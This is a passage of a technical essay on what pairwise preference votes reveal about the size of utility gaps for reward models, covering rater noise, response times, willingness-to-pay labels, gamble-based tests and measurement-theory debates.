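Suppose two raters judge the three answers about the sky many times, and both produce the frequencies of 88, 73 and 95 per cent. One is careful but has mild preferences, with a sensitivity of 3 and utilities of 0, 2/3 and 1. The other is careless but has strong preferences, with a sensitivity of 0.5 and utilities of 0, 4 and 6. Their choices look the same because multiplying sensitivity by utility gives 0, 2 and 3 for both, although going from A to C matters six times as much to the careless rater. We still learn that, for each rater, going from A to B is twice as large an improvement as going from B to C, but we can't compare one rater's improvements with the other's.

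Theorists usually set noise levels by convention. Dong and colleagues, for example, give each rater a separate utility function but set everyone's noise level to 1. This changes no prediction about any one rater, but it gives more consistent raters more weight in averages. Suppose one rater has a sensitivity (the inverse of noise) of 3 and prefers a to b by 1, while another has a sensitivity of 0.5 and prefers b to a by 4. On average, b is better by 1.5. With both noise levels set to 1, the gaps become 3 and 2, so a is better by 0.5 on average.

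If all raters share one utility function, their choices also determine the ratios of their sensitivities. When one rater chooses B over A with log-odds of 2 and another with log-odds of 1, the utility gap is the same for both, so the first rater is twice as sensitive. We can check this on other pairs, where the ratio should again be 2. The overall unit is still arbitrary, as it is whenever the noise level is unknown. Passing the check doesn't prove that the raters share a utility function, since a rater who cares half as much about everything behaves exactly like one who is twice as noisy.

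### Comparing two datasets

Marketing researchers face the same problem when they compare surveys. They often use a logit model, which for two options is the Bradley–Terry model with utility as a weighted sum of attributes. Each coefficient it estimates is an attribute's weight divided by the noise level. Suppose one survey gives coefficients of 2.0, 1.0 and 0.6 for accuracy, clarity and brevity, and another gives 1.0, 0.5 and 0.3. The second survey's respondents may care half as much about all three attributes, or they may have the same weights and twice the noise.

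Joffre Swait and Jordan Louviere proposed a test for comparing noise across datasets in *The Role of the Scale Parameter in the Estimation and Comparison of Multinomial Logit Models* (1993). The analyst first fits each dataset separately, then fits both together with a single set of weights and one free multiplier for the second dataset. If the joint fit is much worse, the two datasets' weights are not proportional, and a difference in noise alone cannot explain how they differ. If the joint fit is nearly as good, the analyst fixes the multiplier at 1 and refits. A worse fit would then show that the scales differ.

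With three attributes, the separate fits have six free coefficients and the joint fit has four. Suppose the separate log-likelihoods add up to −940 and the joint fit reaches −941.5. Twice the difference is 3.0, below the 5 per cent threshold of 5.99 for two fewer coefficients, so the weights could be proportional. If fixing the multiplier at 1 lowers the log-likelihood to −952, twice the further loss is 21, far above the threshold of 3.84 for one fewer coefficient, so the analyst rejects equal scales.

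The test can show whether coefficients are proportional, but not whether a proportional difference comes from noise or from how strongly people feel. Later, more flexible models have the same limitation. *The Generalized Multinomial Logit Model* addresses some researchers' claim that much of the apparent variety in consumers' tastes is only variety in noise by comparing three models on ten datasets. One model gives each consumer a multiplier that scales all the weights together, another lets the weights vary separately, and the third combines the two. If the multiplier improves the fit, people with a large weight on one attribute tend to have large weights on the others, but strong feelings and steady judgement would both produce this pattern.

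Analysts who forget this can draw conclusions that depend on the normalisation they chose. In *Scale Heterogeneity and Its Implications for Discrete Choice Analysis*, Davis, Burton and Kragt use data from two choice experiments to show that reported coefficients change with the arbitrary choice of which noise level to fix. They also point to published papers that overlooked the problem.

Smaller utility gaps and greater noise can have exactly the same effect on choices, as a dispute about choices for the future shows. An experiment in *Alleviating the Constant Stochastic Variance Assumption in Decision Research* suggests that people choose more noisily for the future than for the present. Hutchinson, Zauberman and Meyer (2010) reply that, for choice data, this model is mathematically identical to one in which the utility scale depends on how much people discount the future. For example, if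 next week's snack matters 70 per cent as much as today's, all the utility gaps shrink to 70 per cent of their size. This has the same effect on choices as keeping the gaps the same and increasing the noise by 43 per cent. Hutchinson and colleagues also reanalysed earlier experiments and found no consistent support for the extra noise.

### What pooling does to the gaps

Reward models usually don't account for who supplied each label. Suppose all raters share the same utilities and follow the Bradley–Terry model, but half have a sensitivity of 0.5 and half have a sensitivity of 3. The table shows how often they choose the better answer.

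| True gap | Sensitivity 0.5 | Sensitivity 3 | Pooled | Pooled log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62.2% | 95.3% | 78.8% | 1.31 |
| 2 | 73.1% | 99.8% | 86.4% | 1.85 |
| 4 | 88.1% | 100.0% | 94.0% | 2.76 |

Doubling the true gap multiplies the pooled log-odds by only 1.4, and quadrupling it multiplies them by 2.1. The careful raters are almost unanimous at a gap of 1, so further increases change only the careless raters' votes. When the gap is very small, the pooled log-odds grow by 1.75 per unit of gap, which is the average sensitivity, but when it is very large they grow by only 0.5 per unit.

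The pooled votes therefore don't follow the Bradley–Terry model, although each rater's votes do. Under that model, two steps with log-odds of 1.31 would add up to 2.62, so 93 per cent of raters would choose the best answer over the worst. The actual figure is 86 per cent. The pooled percentage still depends only on the true gap, so the votes fit a Fechner model with a different link function. A method that estimates the link, such as Kallus's, could in principle recover the relative sizes of the gaps.

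This works only if the same mix of raters judges every pair. Suppose careful raters label medical answers with a true gap of 1, and careless raters label poems with a true gap of 4. A Bradley–Terry fit gives the medical answers a gap of 3 and the poems a gap of 2, so the larger true gap gets the smaller estimate. Estimating a single link for the whole dataset cannot correct this, because the link differs between prompts.

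People doing the same task can differ sixfold in how sensitive their choices are to the true gap between the options. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, reanalysed an experiment in which 25 people made 31,854 choices between two tilted bars, picking the one closer to a target angle. The experimenters had set the angles, so the true gaps were known and only the sensitivities had to be estimated. These ranged from 0.45 to 2.70 across people. Judging angles is very different from judging answers, so this range may not apply to raters of language models.

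### Estimating each rater's sensitivity

Several recent methods replace the single noise level with one parameter per rater. Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026), in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, train agents for robotic control and similar tasks. They learn a shared reward function and each rater's sensitivity together, from the formula

P_k(a,b) = σ(α_k × [R(a) − R(b)]),

where σ is the logistic curve, R is the total reward of a trajectory and α_k is the rater's sensitivity. Raters don't have to label the same pairs. α_k can be negative, which means that the rater tends to choose the worse trajectory, and the method then learns from the reverse of the rater's answers.

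Setting the largest |α_k| to 1 fixes the unit. Hosseini and colleagues prove that, if the raters' comparisons overlap enough, the data then determine the reward up to an additive constant and a change of sign. The sign matters because reversing all the rewards and sensitivities leaves every prediction the same but trains the agent to do the opposite of what people want. The method relies on most raters being reliable. When they were, it found the right sign in about 99 per cent of the synthetic settings tested. It also produced better policies than three existing methods on four control tasks. An earlier method that Hosseini and colleagues describe, Relatively Rational, estimates "rationality ratios" between trainers, and a shared utility function can provide only ratios.

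In *PEBS*, Raj (2026) uses PRISM, a public dataset of conversations with language models in which people scored responses from 0 to 100. For each of 1,394 raters, Raj fits a slope and an offset that convert a reward model's output into the rater's own scores. Because many raters gave only a few scores, the method moves each estimate towards the average, and moves it further when the estimate is less certain. If the error variance of a rater's estimated slope equals the true variance in slopes between raters, the final slope is halfway between the rater's own estimate and the average.

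Compared with using one slope and offset for everyone, this reduced the typical error in predicting scores from 25.5 points to 23.3 (8.6 per cent). The Bradley–Terry loss on held-out comparisons fell by 5.7 per cent, though most of the gain came from a minority of raters. The proportion of pairs ranked correctly stayed at 68.3 per cent, since rescaling a rater's scores by a positive slope doesn't change their order. The individual slopes evidently contain some information about magnitudes. But a steep slope may reflect either strong preferences or a tendency to use the whole scale, so Raj's method doesn't show which raters care most.

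*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) proposes scoring raters' reliability by whether their answers stay the same over time, under different wordings and when the responses are reordered. A developer could then give unreliable raters less weight in the training loss. This may reduce the influence of inattentive raters, but it will also reduce the influence of careful raters who are nearly indifferent between the responses, because their answers will be inconsistent too.

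Weighting also does little to correct the gaps. If the careless raters in the table get one-fifth of the careful raters' weight, the pooled log-odds for gaps of 1 and 2 become 2.17 and 3.01, so the second is still only 1.4 times the first. To recover the factor of 2, the developer has to put each rater's sensitivity inside the link function, as Hosseini and colleagues do.

### Noise that depends on the pair

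The noise can also vary from pair to pair for a single rater. He and Natenzon illustrate this with an experiment, published in 1969, in which Tversky and Russo asked prison inmates in Michigan which of two rectangles had the larger area. For the same difference in area, the inmates were right 85 per cent of the time when the rectangles had similar shapes, but only 67 per cent of the time when the shapes differed more. Under a Bradley–Terry model, these rates would imply that the difference was 2.4 times as large for the rectangles with similar shapes.

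He and Natenzon's moderate utility model accounts for this by dividing the utility gap by d(a,b), which measures how different the options are:

P(a,b) = F([u(a) − u(b)] / d(a,b)).

The values of d must satisfy the triangle inequality, so d(a, c) is never greater than d(a, b) + d(b, c). He and Natenzon prove that a finite set of choice frequencies fits this model if and only if it satisfies moderate stochastic transitivity.

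The added flexibility removes nearly all the information about magnitudes. In their proof, He and Natenzon fit every such set of frequencies with whole-number utilities, one apart for each place in the ranking. The three answers about the sky fit utilities of 0, 1 and 2, with a logistic link and distances of 0.50 between A and B, 1.01 between B and C, and 0.68 between A and C. The Bradley–Terry utilities of 0, 2 and 3 fit equally well, with all the distances equal. The improvements from A to B and from B to C are the same size under the first set of utilities, but under the second, the improvement from A to B is twice as large. The choices still determine the order of the utilities and sometimes the order of two distances. If a is the best of three options and c is the worst, and people choose a over b more often than a over c, then b must be closer to a than c is.

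Equal noise is the simpler assumption, and a model with a free distance for every pair can explain almost anything. Still, the choice between them can change substantive conclusions, as in Buschena and Zilberman's *Generalized expected utility, heteroscedastic error, and path dependence in risky choice* (2000), a study of choices between gambles. According to *Time Will Tell* (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer, 2018), the study's data favoured alternatives to expected utility when noise was assumed equal for all pairs, but no alternative improved on expected utility when noise could vary between pairs. In 2008, Buschena and Zilberman published an erratum saying that a programming error had affected the numbers and, in places, the interpretation of the results. The reversal is therefore weak evidence about how people choose between gambles, though it illustrates how the noise assumption can determine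 which theory the data favour.

Hakim (2022), in *Structural Analyses of Behavioral Errors*, compared equal noise with three models in which the noise depends on the pair, using 36 choices between lotteries by each of 413 Danish adults. Under expected utility, two of the three fitted better than equal noise, but the third, decision field theory, fitted worse. When people could also weigh probabilities unevenly, all three fitted better than equal noise, and decision field theory fitted best. Whether letting the noise vary improves the fit therefore depends on how it varies. The estimates of risk aversion under expected utility, however, hardly depended on the noise model.

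One of Hakim's models, contextual utility, comes from Wilcox's *Stochastically More Risk Averse*. Wilcox objects that if noise is equal, a person with a more risk-averse utility function is not always more likely to choose the safer gamble, again because of the unit of utility. Cavagnaro and Regenwetter (2023), in *Probabilistic Choice Induced by Strength of Preference*, consider people who prefer $25 for certain to a 10 per cent chance of $100. Under a standard formula, the utility gap is 19.0 for a mildly risk-seeking person and 2.1 for a risk-averse one. With a logistic link and a sensitivity of 1, the first person would almost never choose the gamble, while the second would choose it about one time in nine, because the formula puts their utilities in different units. Contextual utility makes the noise proportional to the difference in utility between the best and worst outcomes on offer,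 so changing the unit no longer makes a person look more or less consistent.

### Close answers and hidden differences

An even vote may mean that two answers are about equally good. It may also mean that one contains a serious error that raters rarely notice. Xing describes the first kind of comparison as hard because close and the second as hard because hidden. The model behind the distinction draws on the economic theory of rational inattention, in which people limit the effort they spend on a decision because gathering information is costly. For each pair,

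log-odds = η + β × Δ,

where Δ is the difference in reward that a rater would find after full deliberation. The attention multiplier β shows how much of this difference gets through. The default η covers influences that have nothing to do with the deliberated reward, such as the order of presentation or an attractive format. (Here, β and η can differ from pair to pair.)

Xing's Proposition 3 shows that choice probabilities alone cannot separate rewards, attention multipliers and defaults. For any rewards and any non-negative attention multipliers, setting each default to the observed log-odds minus β × Δ reproduces the data exactly. For the answers about the sky, we could reverse the ranking and give A, B and C rewards of 2, 1 and 0. With all multipliers at 1, defaults of 3 for B against A, 2 for C against B and 5 for C against A produce the original 88, 73 and 95 per cent.

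Ruling out defaults restores the order of the rewards but not the sizes of the gaps between them. Rewards of 0, 1 and 10 fit the same votes if the multipliers are 2 for A and B, 0.11 for B and C, and 0.3 for A and C. This is possible because the model has at least one free number for each frequency it must match. More votes of the same kind would not help, but an analyst who could justify a restriction, such as that attention depends only on the length of the answers, might learn much more.

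Uneven attention can make a Bradley–Terry fit rank answers wrongly even when the majority prefers the better answer in every pair. In Xing's example, A, B and C have true rewards of 2, 1 and 0. A beats each of the others with 60 per cent of the vote, but B beats C with 88 per cent because C's flaws are obvious next to B. The fit scores A at about 0.98, B at about 1.11 and C at 0, which wrongly places B above A. This agrees with the earlier result that such fits rank responses by average win rate, which is 64 per cent for B and 60 per cent for A.

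To look for uneven attention in real data, Xing analysed 15,001 votes on 74 pairs of language models from Chatbot Arena, the LMSYS leaderboard. Xing tested whether the log-odds sum to zero around cycles of models, as the Bradley–Terry model requires. The part of the log-odds that no scores could reproduce made up 4.2 per cent of the total sum of squares, compared with an average of 2.5 per cent in simulations where the Bradley–Terry model was true. A share this large would arise by chance less than 1 per cent of the time. But the misfit is small, and the evidence weakens when ties count as half a win for each side.

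This result rules out only scalar scores with a logistic link, though Xing takes it to rule out every scalar score. In the pooling example, the log-odds around a cycle add up to 1.31 + 1.31 − 1.85 = 0.77, although all the raters share one utility function. Xing acknowledges that combining votes from many people and prompts could produce the same pattern.

Xing proposes obtaining evidence from outside the votes, such as response times, and getting raters to attend more closely to the comparisons that matter. Greater attention would help even if the developer only wanted to know which answer is better. When β × Δ is 1 and there is no default, any method needs at least 4 labels to keep the chance of picking the wrong answer to 5 per cent, and at least 325 if attention is ten times lower. A developer could also give some raters more time or a list of checked facts and see whether the vote changes.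 If an even split becomes 90 to 10, the first vote failed to show a difference between the answers. If it stays even, the answers may be close, or the help may not have been enough.

### Gaps on different prompts

Comparisons between responses to the same prompt don't determine how high that prompt's scores should be relative to another prompt's. If a medical answer scores 5 and an answer about the sky scores 3, we can't conclude from the votes that the medical answer is better. A reward model puts all its scores on one scale, but the relative levels across prompts come from how the network generalises, and the comparisons never test them.

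*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) gives the same warning about leaderboard ratings. It fits a separate set of Bradley–Terry ratings for each judge and group of contestants, on a scale where a 400-point gap means odds of 10 to 1. Each fit has its own arbitrary zero, so the difference between ratings from two groups has no clear meaning.

Gaps are easier to compare across prompts than levels, because the arbitrary zero cancels, but the comparison still requires equal noise. Suppose 73 per cent of raters prefer C to B for the question about the sky, and 73 per cent prefer E to D for a medical question. The Bradley–Terry model assigns a gap of 1 to both. But if the medical error is hard to spot and the sensitivity on that prompt is only 0.2, the true medical gap is 5. A reward model trained on these votes would undervalue the medical improvement by a factor of five, and a policy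 that had to trade one prompt against the other could choose wrongly. No test within either prompt would reveal this, because changing the sensitivity rescales all the gaps on a prompt together.

Comparisons across prompts could reveal it. Suppose 95 per cent of raters consider C a better answer to its question than D is to the medical one, and 88 per cent say the same of B. With a sensitivity of 1, C is 3 above D and B is 2 above D, so C is 1 above B. If 88 per cent also consider E better than C, then E is 2 above C and therefore 5 above D. This calculation doesn't use the votes within a prompt, so their noise doesn't affect it. But it assumes that all the comparisons across prompts are equally noisy, which may not hold, because raters who overlook the error in D when comparing it with E may also overlook it when comparing it with C.

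## Whether response times, money and gambles agree with choice frequencies

A near-unanimous vote may mean that one answer is much better, or only that the difference is easy to see. To find out which, we can measure strength of preference another way and check whether it gives the same utility scale. Researchers have measured how quickly people choose, how much they say they would pay for the better option, and what risks they would take to get it.

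### What fast choices reveal

Alós-Ferrer and colleagues start from the point that little can be inferred from choice frequencies when the noise can take any form. In one of their examples, a person chooses between 1 for certain and a gamble that pays 20 with a probability of 1 in 20 and otherwise nothing. The person values a sum m at m^α, where α varies evenly between 0.4 and 1.4 across occasions. The sure payment is always worth 1, while the gamble is worth 20^α / 20, which exceeds 1 only when α does. The person therefore takes the gamble 40 per cent of the time. But the gamble is worth 1.05 on average, because its value rises well above 1 when α is high. If the preferred option is the one with the higher average utility, the person prefers the gamble but chooses the sure payment 60 per cent of the time.

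The preference in this example depends on whether we average values or their logarithms, although both scales describe the same choices. The logarithm of the gamble's value averages −0.30 and the logarithm of the sure payment's value is 0, so on the logarithmic scale the person prefers the sure payment to the gamble.

Response times can help decide between them. People choose faster when a choice is easier, even if they only have to say which of two numbers is larger. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues assume that response time falls as the momentary utility gap grows, along a curve called the chronometric function. Its shape can be unknown, but it must be the same whichever option is ahead. If the gap in value determines the speed, the fastest fifth of the choices will all be for the gamble, because its lead can reach 2.3 and the sure payment's lead never exceeds 0.83. If the gap in logarithms determines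 the speed, the fastest choices will be for the sure payment.

Their Theorem 1 states that a has at least as high an average utility as b if, for every time t,

P(a,b) × F(a,t) ≥ P(b,a) × F(b,t),

where F(a,t) is the share of the choices of a that take no longer than t. In other words, whatever time limit we pick, at least as many of the choices made within it are for a as for b. Suppose 73 of 100 raters choose C over B. If C leads at every time limit, it is better on average. If all 27 votes for B are quicker than any vote for C, the minority may care so much that B is better on average, and the theorem doesn't apply. Benkert, Liu and Netzer (2024), in *Time is Knowledge*, cite an existing dataset in which this condition reveals a preference for slightly more than 60 per cent of the noisy choices.

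Stronger assumptions about the noise allow stronger conclusions:

| Assumption about the noise | What choice frequencies show | What response times add |
|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing about which option is better | Often, which of two compared options is better |
| Symmetric for each pair | Which of two compared options is better | Often, which is better of two options that people have compared only with a third |
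| One symmetric distribution for all pairs | Also which is better of two options compared only with a third | How often people would choose one of those two over the other |

Response times help when the noise is symmetric, as the 88 votes for B over A illustrate. With symmetric noise, the momentary gap falls below zero as often as it exceeds twice its average. Since 12 votes went to A, 12 of the votes for B must have come from gaps of more than twice the average, and these were the fastest. The time of the 12th-fastest vote for B therefore corresponds to twice the average gap between A and B. Likewise, the time of the 27th-fastest vote for C over B corresponds to twice the average gap between B and C. If these two votes took 5 and 7 seconds respectively, the average gap between A and B is larger than the one between B and C, even if one pair is noisier than the other. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues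 use such times only to rank options, but the times also rank the gaps, provided that all pairs share one chronometric function. Suppes and Winet proved that an order of gaps fixes an interval scale when the set of options is rich enough.

When all pairs share one noise distribution, response times can predict the result of a comparison nobody has made. Suppose raters have compared B with A and C with A, but not C with B. Half of the momentary gaps between B and A exceed their average, so the 50th-fastest vote for B marks that average. If that vote took 8 seconds, and 73 of the 95 votes for C over A took no longer, then 73 per cent of raters should choose C over B. The Bradley–Terry model makes nearly the same prediction from the 88 votes for B and the 95 for C, but it has to assume a logistic curve. If only 60 of the votes for C had been that fast, the logistic curve would be wrong. In the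 2021 journal version, Alós-Ferrer and colleagues report that their tools predict choices with remarkable accuracy.

How much more we can learn from response times depends on how well we know the chronometric function. Benkert and colleagues explain that an analyst who knew it exactly could recover the whole distribution of momentary gaps. An analyst who knows less can detect only the properties that hold under every chronometric function that is still possible. Benkert and colleagues apply this approach to whether an extra dollar adds less to happiness as people get richer. In survey data, the response times were compatible with decreasing marginal happiness and clearly ruled out increasing marginal happiness.

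### Speed, caution and difficulty

Experiments on risky choices, and on choices between earlier and later payments, have found that people decide faster as the utility gap estimated from their choices grows. The drift-diffusion model, which psychologists use to explain both choices and their timing, accounts for this. Evidence drifts towards the better option at a rate equal to the utility gap g, with random fluctuations, and the person chooses when it reaches a threshold h in either direction. Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Preference Learning with Response Time*, use two formulas that follow from the model:

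P(a,b) = 1 / (1 + exp(−2hg))

average time = (h / g) × tanh(hg),

where tanh is a curve that rises from 0 towards 1. The first formula is the Bradley–Terry model with a sensitivity of 2h. With h equal to 1, the two measures behave very differently when the gap is large:

| Utility gap | Better option wins | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88.1% | 0.76 |
| 2 | 98.2% | 0.48 |
| 4 | 99.97% | 0.25 |

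Increasing the gap from 2 to 4 adds less than two percentage points to the win rate but nearly halves the response time. Sawarni and colleagues prove that when rewards are a weighted sum of features, the error of estimates from choices alone grows exponentially with the size of the rewards, but only polynomially when response times are included. *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (2024) also finds that response times add the most information when preferences are strong.

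Response times could also distinguish raters who have the same choice frequencies. Suppose two raters both choose B over A 88 per cent of the time, one with a gap of 1 and a threshold of 1, and the other with a gap of 0.5 and a threshold of 2. The second rater, who has milder preferences but is more careful, takes four times as long. However, this assumes that the evidence fluctuates equally for both. If a rater's gap, threshold and fluctuations all doubled, neither the choices nor the times would change. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) shows in theory that times let a reward model adapt to new raters when labels alone do not, but it assumes the same threshold and the same fluctuations for everyone.

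Reading time is another problem because it depends on the text as well as the reader. Benkert and colleagues suggest dividing each person's response times by the time that person takes on a simple baseline question. That corrects for slow people but not for hard comparisons. They cite Tversky's example of two choices, one between a trip to Paris and the same trip plus a dollar, and the other between Paris and Rome. People make the first choice more quickly and consistently, but that doesn't make the dollar important. Similarly, raters would choose the answer with one corrected spelling mistake almost unanimously and almost at once, so times and frequencies would agree but both would wrongly indicate a large gap.

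### Ranking comparisons by strength

*ResponseRank* uses strength of preference to train reward models, with few assumptions about how to measure it. The method divides comparisons into groups, such as one for each rater, and ranks the comparisons within each group, for example from fastest to slowest. It then trains the reward model to put a larger gap between the rewards of the two options when a comparison ranks higher. If each rater has a separate group, the method never compares one rater's times with another's, and it uses only the order of the times.

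The training loss treats a ranking of comparisons as a series of draws. If g is the gap between the winner's score and the loser's, the chance that a comparison is drawn next is exp(g) divided by the sum of exp(gap) over all entries not yet ranked. A dummy entry with a gap of zero always comes last, so training pushes each winner's score above the loser's. With one comparison in a group, the loss is the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss. The sizes of the gaps therefore still depend partly on an exponential formula, although the data contain only their order.

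The first tests simulated raters who differed in speed, with 50 comparisons per trial, and measured the correlation between true and predicted utility gaps. When choices followed a Bradley–Terry model and response times followed a noisy formula, the correlation was 0.53 with the ordinary loss and 0.68 with *ResponseRank*. When a drift-diffusion model generated both, the correlations were 0.50 and 0.56. Across the simulations, *ResponseRank* matched the ordinary loss with 61 to 83 per cent of the data. A rival method that assumed an exact formula for response times reached only 0.24 with the Bradley–Terry raters, but 0.69 when they all worked at the same speed.

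Real response times were less useful in the MultiPref dataset, which contains about 10,000 pairs of responses, each judged by four of 227 crowdworkers. Ranking by annotation time did poorly, perhaps because the recorded times included time spent on extra questions and written justifications. Ranking by agreement among the four raters raised the score on RewardBench 2, a test for reward models, by 3.0 points. Ranking by whether a rater called the preference clear or slight raised the score by 0.6 points, which was not statistically significant.

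Agreement between raters, the signal that worked, is itself largely a choice frequency. The 3.0-point gain therefore shows that frequencies are useful in training, but not that an independent measure of preference strength gives the same scale. The comparison was also uneven, because the ordinary model learned from one vote per pair while the agreement scores used all four.

The more strongly people say they prefer an option, the more consistently they seem to choose it, at least roughly. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated their judgements after three days and favoured the same response in 68 per cent of 75 comparisons. "Slightly better" judgements were so inconsistent that the later tests used only "much better" ones.

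Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026), in *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*, ask whether strength labels could also reveal a prompt's noise level. They turn each label into a margin in fixed units, subtract it from the reward gap and divide the result by a scale for the prompt. They prove that the resulting values determine the scale only if it is impossible to give each response a number so that the margins are the differences between those numbers. Margins of 1 for B over A, 1 for C over B and 1 for C over A would work, because no three numbers have those differences. If the margin for C over A were 2, the scale could not be determined, because 0, 1 and 2 have the required differences. Labels that exactly matched utility gaps therefore could not reveal the noise level. Most prompts in their data have only one pair of responses, which can never determine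 the scale, so they estimate it by pooling prompts.

### What people would pay for a better answer

In *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, Whitfill and Slocum compare correcting an obvious spelling mistake with correcting dangerous medical advice. Nearly everyone would prefer the corrected response in both cases, so choice frequencies don't show which correction matters more. To measure how much each improvement matters, they asked raters for the most they would pay to get the better response instead of the worse one. Five raters made more than 25,000 of these judgements on responses from Chatbot Arena and an Anthropic dataset. The raters reported that naming a price made each comparison take 6 to 10 per cent longer.

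Whitfill and Slocum trained one model to make its reward gaps match the prices, and another with ordinary DPO on the choices alone. The first model's squared error in predicting prices on held-out pairs was 55.92 per cent lower, so the prices evidently follow a pattern that a model can learn. This is weak evidence that the Bradley–Terry gaps are wrong, because only the first model had trained on prices. Squared error also penalises a difference in units. If the prices are 1, 2 and 3, predictions of 2, 4 and 6 get every ratio right but have the same squared error as predicting zero every time. Whitfill and Slocum reduce this problem by giving the prices the same standard deviation as Bradley–Terry rewards. The correlation used in *ResponseRank* would avoid it altogether.

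They also argue that the prices should follow a logistic distribution if the Bradley–Terry model is correct, and find that the actual distribution is more peaked. This argument fails because the model's logistic curve describes the noise in choices between two given responses and doesn't restrict how utility gaps vary from one pair to another.

The trained language models provide better evidence. Claude 3.7 Sonnet judged how important each improvement was and whether it concerned substance or style.

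| Measure | DPO | Trained on prices |
|---|---|---|
| Favours the preferred response | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| Same, weighted by price | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| Same, weighted by Claude's rating of importance | 46.0% | 49.0% |
| Same, improvements in substance only | 44.8% | 47.2% |
| Same, improvements in style only | 66.7% | 55.6% |
| Wins against GPT-4 on Arena-Hard | 3.8% | 5.9% |

The model trained on prices lost accuracy on style and gained some on substance, as expected if prices reflect importance. The size of the benefit is uncertain, because the lead in the price-weighted row grew from 4 points to 28 when the KL weight was 0.01 instead of 0.1. The two models scored within half a point of each other on three tests of knowledge and reasoning.

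The most direct check is the experiment in which raters also chose between whole models that differed on three prompts. The two training methods favoured different models in 48 cases. Raters liked the price-based method's pick at least as much as the alternative in 92 per cent of these cases, and DPO's pick in 33 per cent. Prices therefore predicted how raters weighed one prompt against another. But DPO used only the raters' choices on individual prompts, so the result shows that prices are better than counting wins, not whether they are better than choice frequencies.

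Raters did not have to pay the prices they stated, but Whitfill and Slocum cite experimental research in which stated and paid amounts were not very different. Exaggerating every price by the same factor would change only the unit of the scale, but raters might exaggerate more for safety than for style, which would distort the ratios.

The method also assumes that $5 is worth five times as much to a rater as $1. This may be false even for a few cents, as it was for most subjects in the Stanford experiment of 1954. The problem is more serious between raters, because a dollar matters less to someone rich. Whitfill and Slocum deal with differences between raters by dividing each rater's prices by the standard deviation of that rater's prices, but this can also remove real differences. If one rater prices two medical corrections at $100 and $200, and another prices two spelling corrections at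 $1 and $2, both sets become 2 and 4. Each training example had only one rater, so we can't tell from the data which differences came from the raters and which from the prompts. The dataset also mixes labels in money with labels in multiples of a reference improvement.

### Frequencies against coin tosses

Davidson and Marschak worked out when choice frequencies and gambles give the same scale. Write ad for a gamble with an even chance of a or d. A single utility function can explain both the frequencies and the choices between gambles only if, for any four options,

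P(a,b) ≥ P(c,d) exactly when P(ad,bc) ≥ 1/2.

The left side uses choice frequencies to compare the gap between a and b with the gap between c and d. The right side uses gambles to compare the same two gaps, as the Stanford experiments did.

For the answers about the sky, raters choose B over A more often than C over B. With a = d = B, b = A and c = C, the condition therefore requires at least half of the raters to choose B for certain over a coin toss between A and C. If A, B and C have utilities of 0, 2 and 3 and the link is logistic, the toss has an expected utility of 1.5, so 62 per cent should choose B.

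The raters might choose the toss instead. Suppose 0, 2 and 3 describe how strongly they prefer each answer, but they evaluate gambles by the squares, 0, 4 and 9. The toss is then worth 4.5 and B only 4. Raters who dislike risk might do the opposite and choose B when the frequencies imply that the toss is better. This would happen if the strengths were 0, 1 and 3 and they evaluated gambles by the square roots, which make B worth 1 and the toss 0.87. The condition tests whether the same scale fits both kinds of choice. If it fails, we still don't know which scale shows how much better one answer is.

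Choice frequencies and gambles can disagree about utility differences even when the data pass simpler tests. Suppose people choose a over b 80 per cent of the time, c over d 70 per cent of the time, and an even-chance gamble between b and c over one between a and d 60 per cent of the time. The frequencies imply that the utility difference between a and b is larger than that between c and d, while the gambles imply the reverse. Davidson and Marschak show that data like these can satisfy both the quadruple condition and the requirement that an even-chance gamble be the stochastic midpoint of its two outcomes. Their experiment tested only transitivity, which doesn't imply that the two scales agree.

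Mosteller and Nogee's data provide some evidence of agreement. They measured utilities from bets that a subject accepted about half the time, so the other bets could be used to compare those utilities with choice frequencies. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues point out that subjects chose the better option more often as the measured utility gap grew. But every choice involved a bet, so attitudes to risk affected both measures. The result supports a link between choice frequencies and gaps in risky utility, but doesn't show that choices between sure options would produce the same gaps.

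We could compare utilities measured with and without risk using the earlier trade-offs between salary and holiday, which put $44,000 exactly halfway in value between $40,000 and $49,000. If the same scale applies to risky choices, the person should find $44,000 for certain as good as an even chance of $40,000 or $49,000. If they need better odds of getting $49,000, either their utility scale for gambles is different or they give a 50% chance of the higher salary less than 50% weight.

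A test of choice frequencies has to use something other than sums of money, because people always choose the larger sum. Written answers are more suitable, since raters often disagree about them or change their minds. In the sky example, a test with about 130 raters choosing between B and the coin toss would have an 80 per cent chance of distinguishing the predicted 62 per cent from an even split. The raters would have to imagine receiving A or C at random and judge the toss before knowing the result.

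## Which statements about reward scores are meaningful

Developers often report that a model's average reward rose by, say, 0.5. Whether that figure reflects a property of the responses depends on which other scores would have fitted the comparisons equally well. Developers have rarely checked whether gambles, prices or response times would give the same scale.

### The rule and the football numbers

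In the 1930s, a committee of the British Association for the Advancement of Science spent seven years debating whether anyone could measure human sensation, and its 19 members never agreed. Stevens thought they were arguing about the meaning of "measurement". He proposed classifying a scale by the changes to its numbers that leave it as useful as before, and using only statistics that remain valid under those changes. Suppose three responses score 0, 2 and 4. The middle response is the median, and its score equals the average. Squaring the scores keeps the responses in the same order, so the middle one is still the median, but its score is now 4 and the average is 6.7. Medians therefore suit an ordinal scale, while averages need an interval scale.

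Suppes and Zinnes made the rule exact by defining a numerical statement as meaningful if no permissible transformation changes whether it is true. "Answer A scores higher than answer C" is false for the answers about the sky, but still meaningful, because no increasing transformation could make it true. When we infer utilities from comparisons, the permissible transformations are those that the data and our assumptions don't rule out. Better data or a stronger assumption can therefore make a statement meaningful.

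The psychometrician Frederic Lord argued against the rule in 1953 with a story about a professor who sells football numbers from a vending machine. The first-year team complains that its numbers are too low. A statistician averages them and shows that a fair machine would almost never produce an average that low. When the professor objects that football numbers are only labels, the statistician answers that the calculation works the same way whatever the numbers represent.

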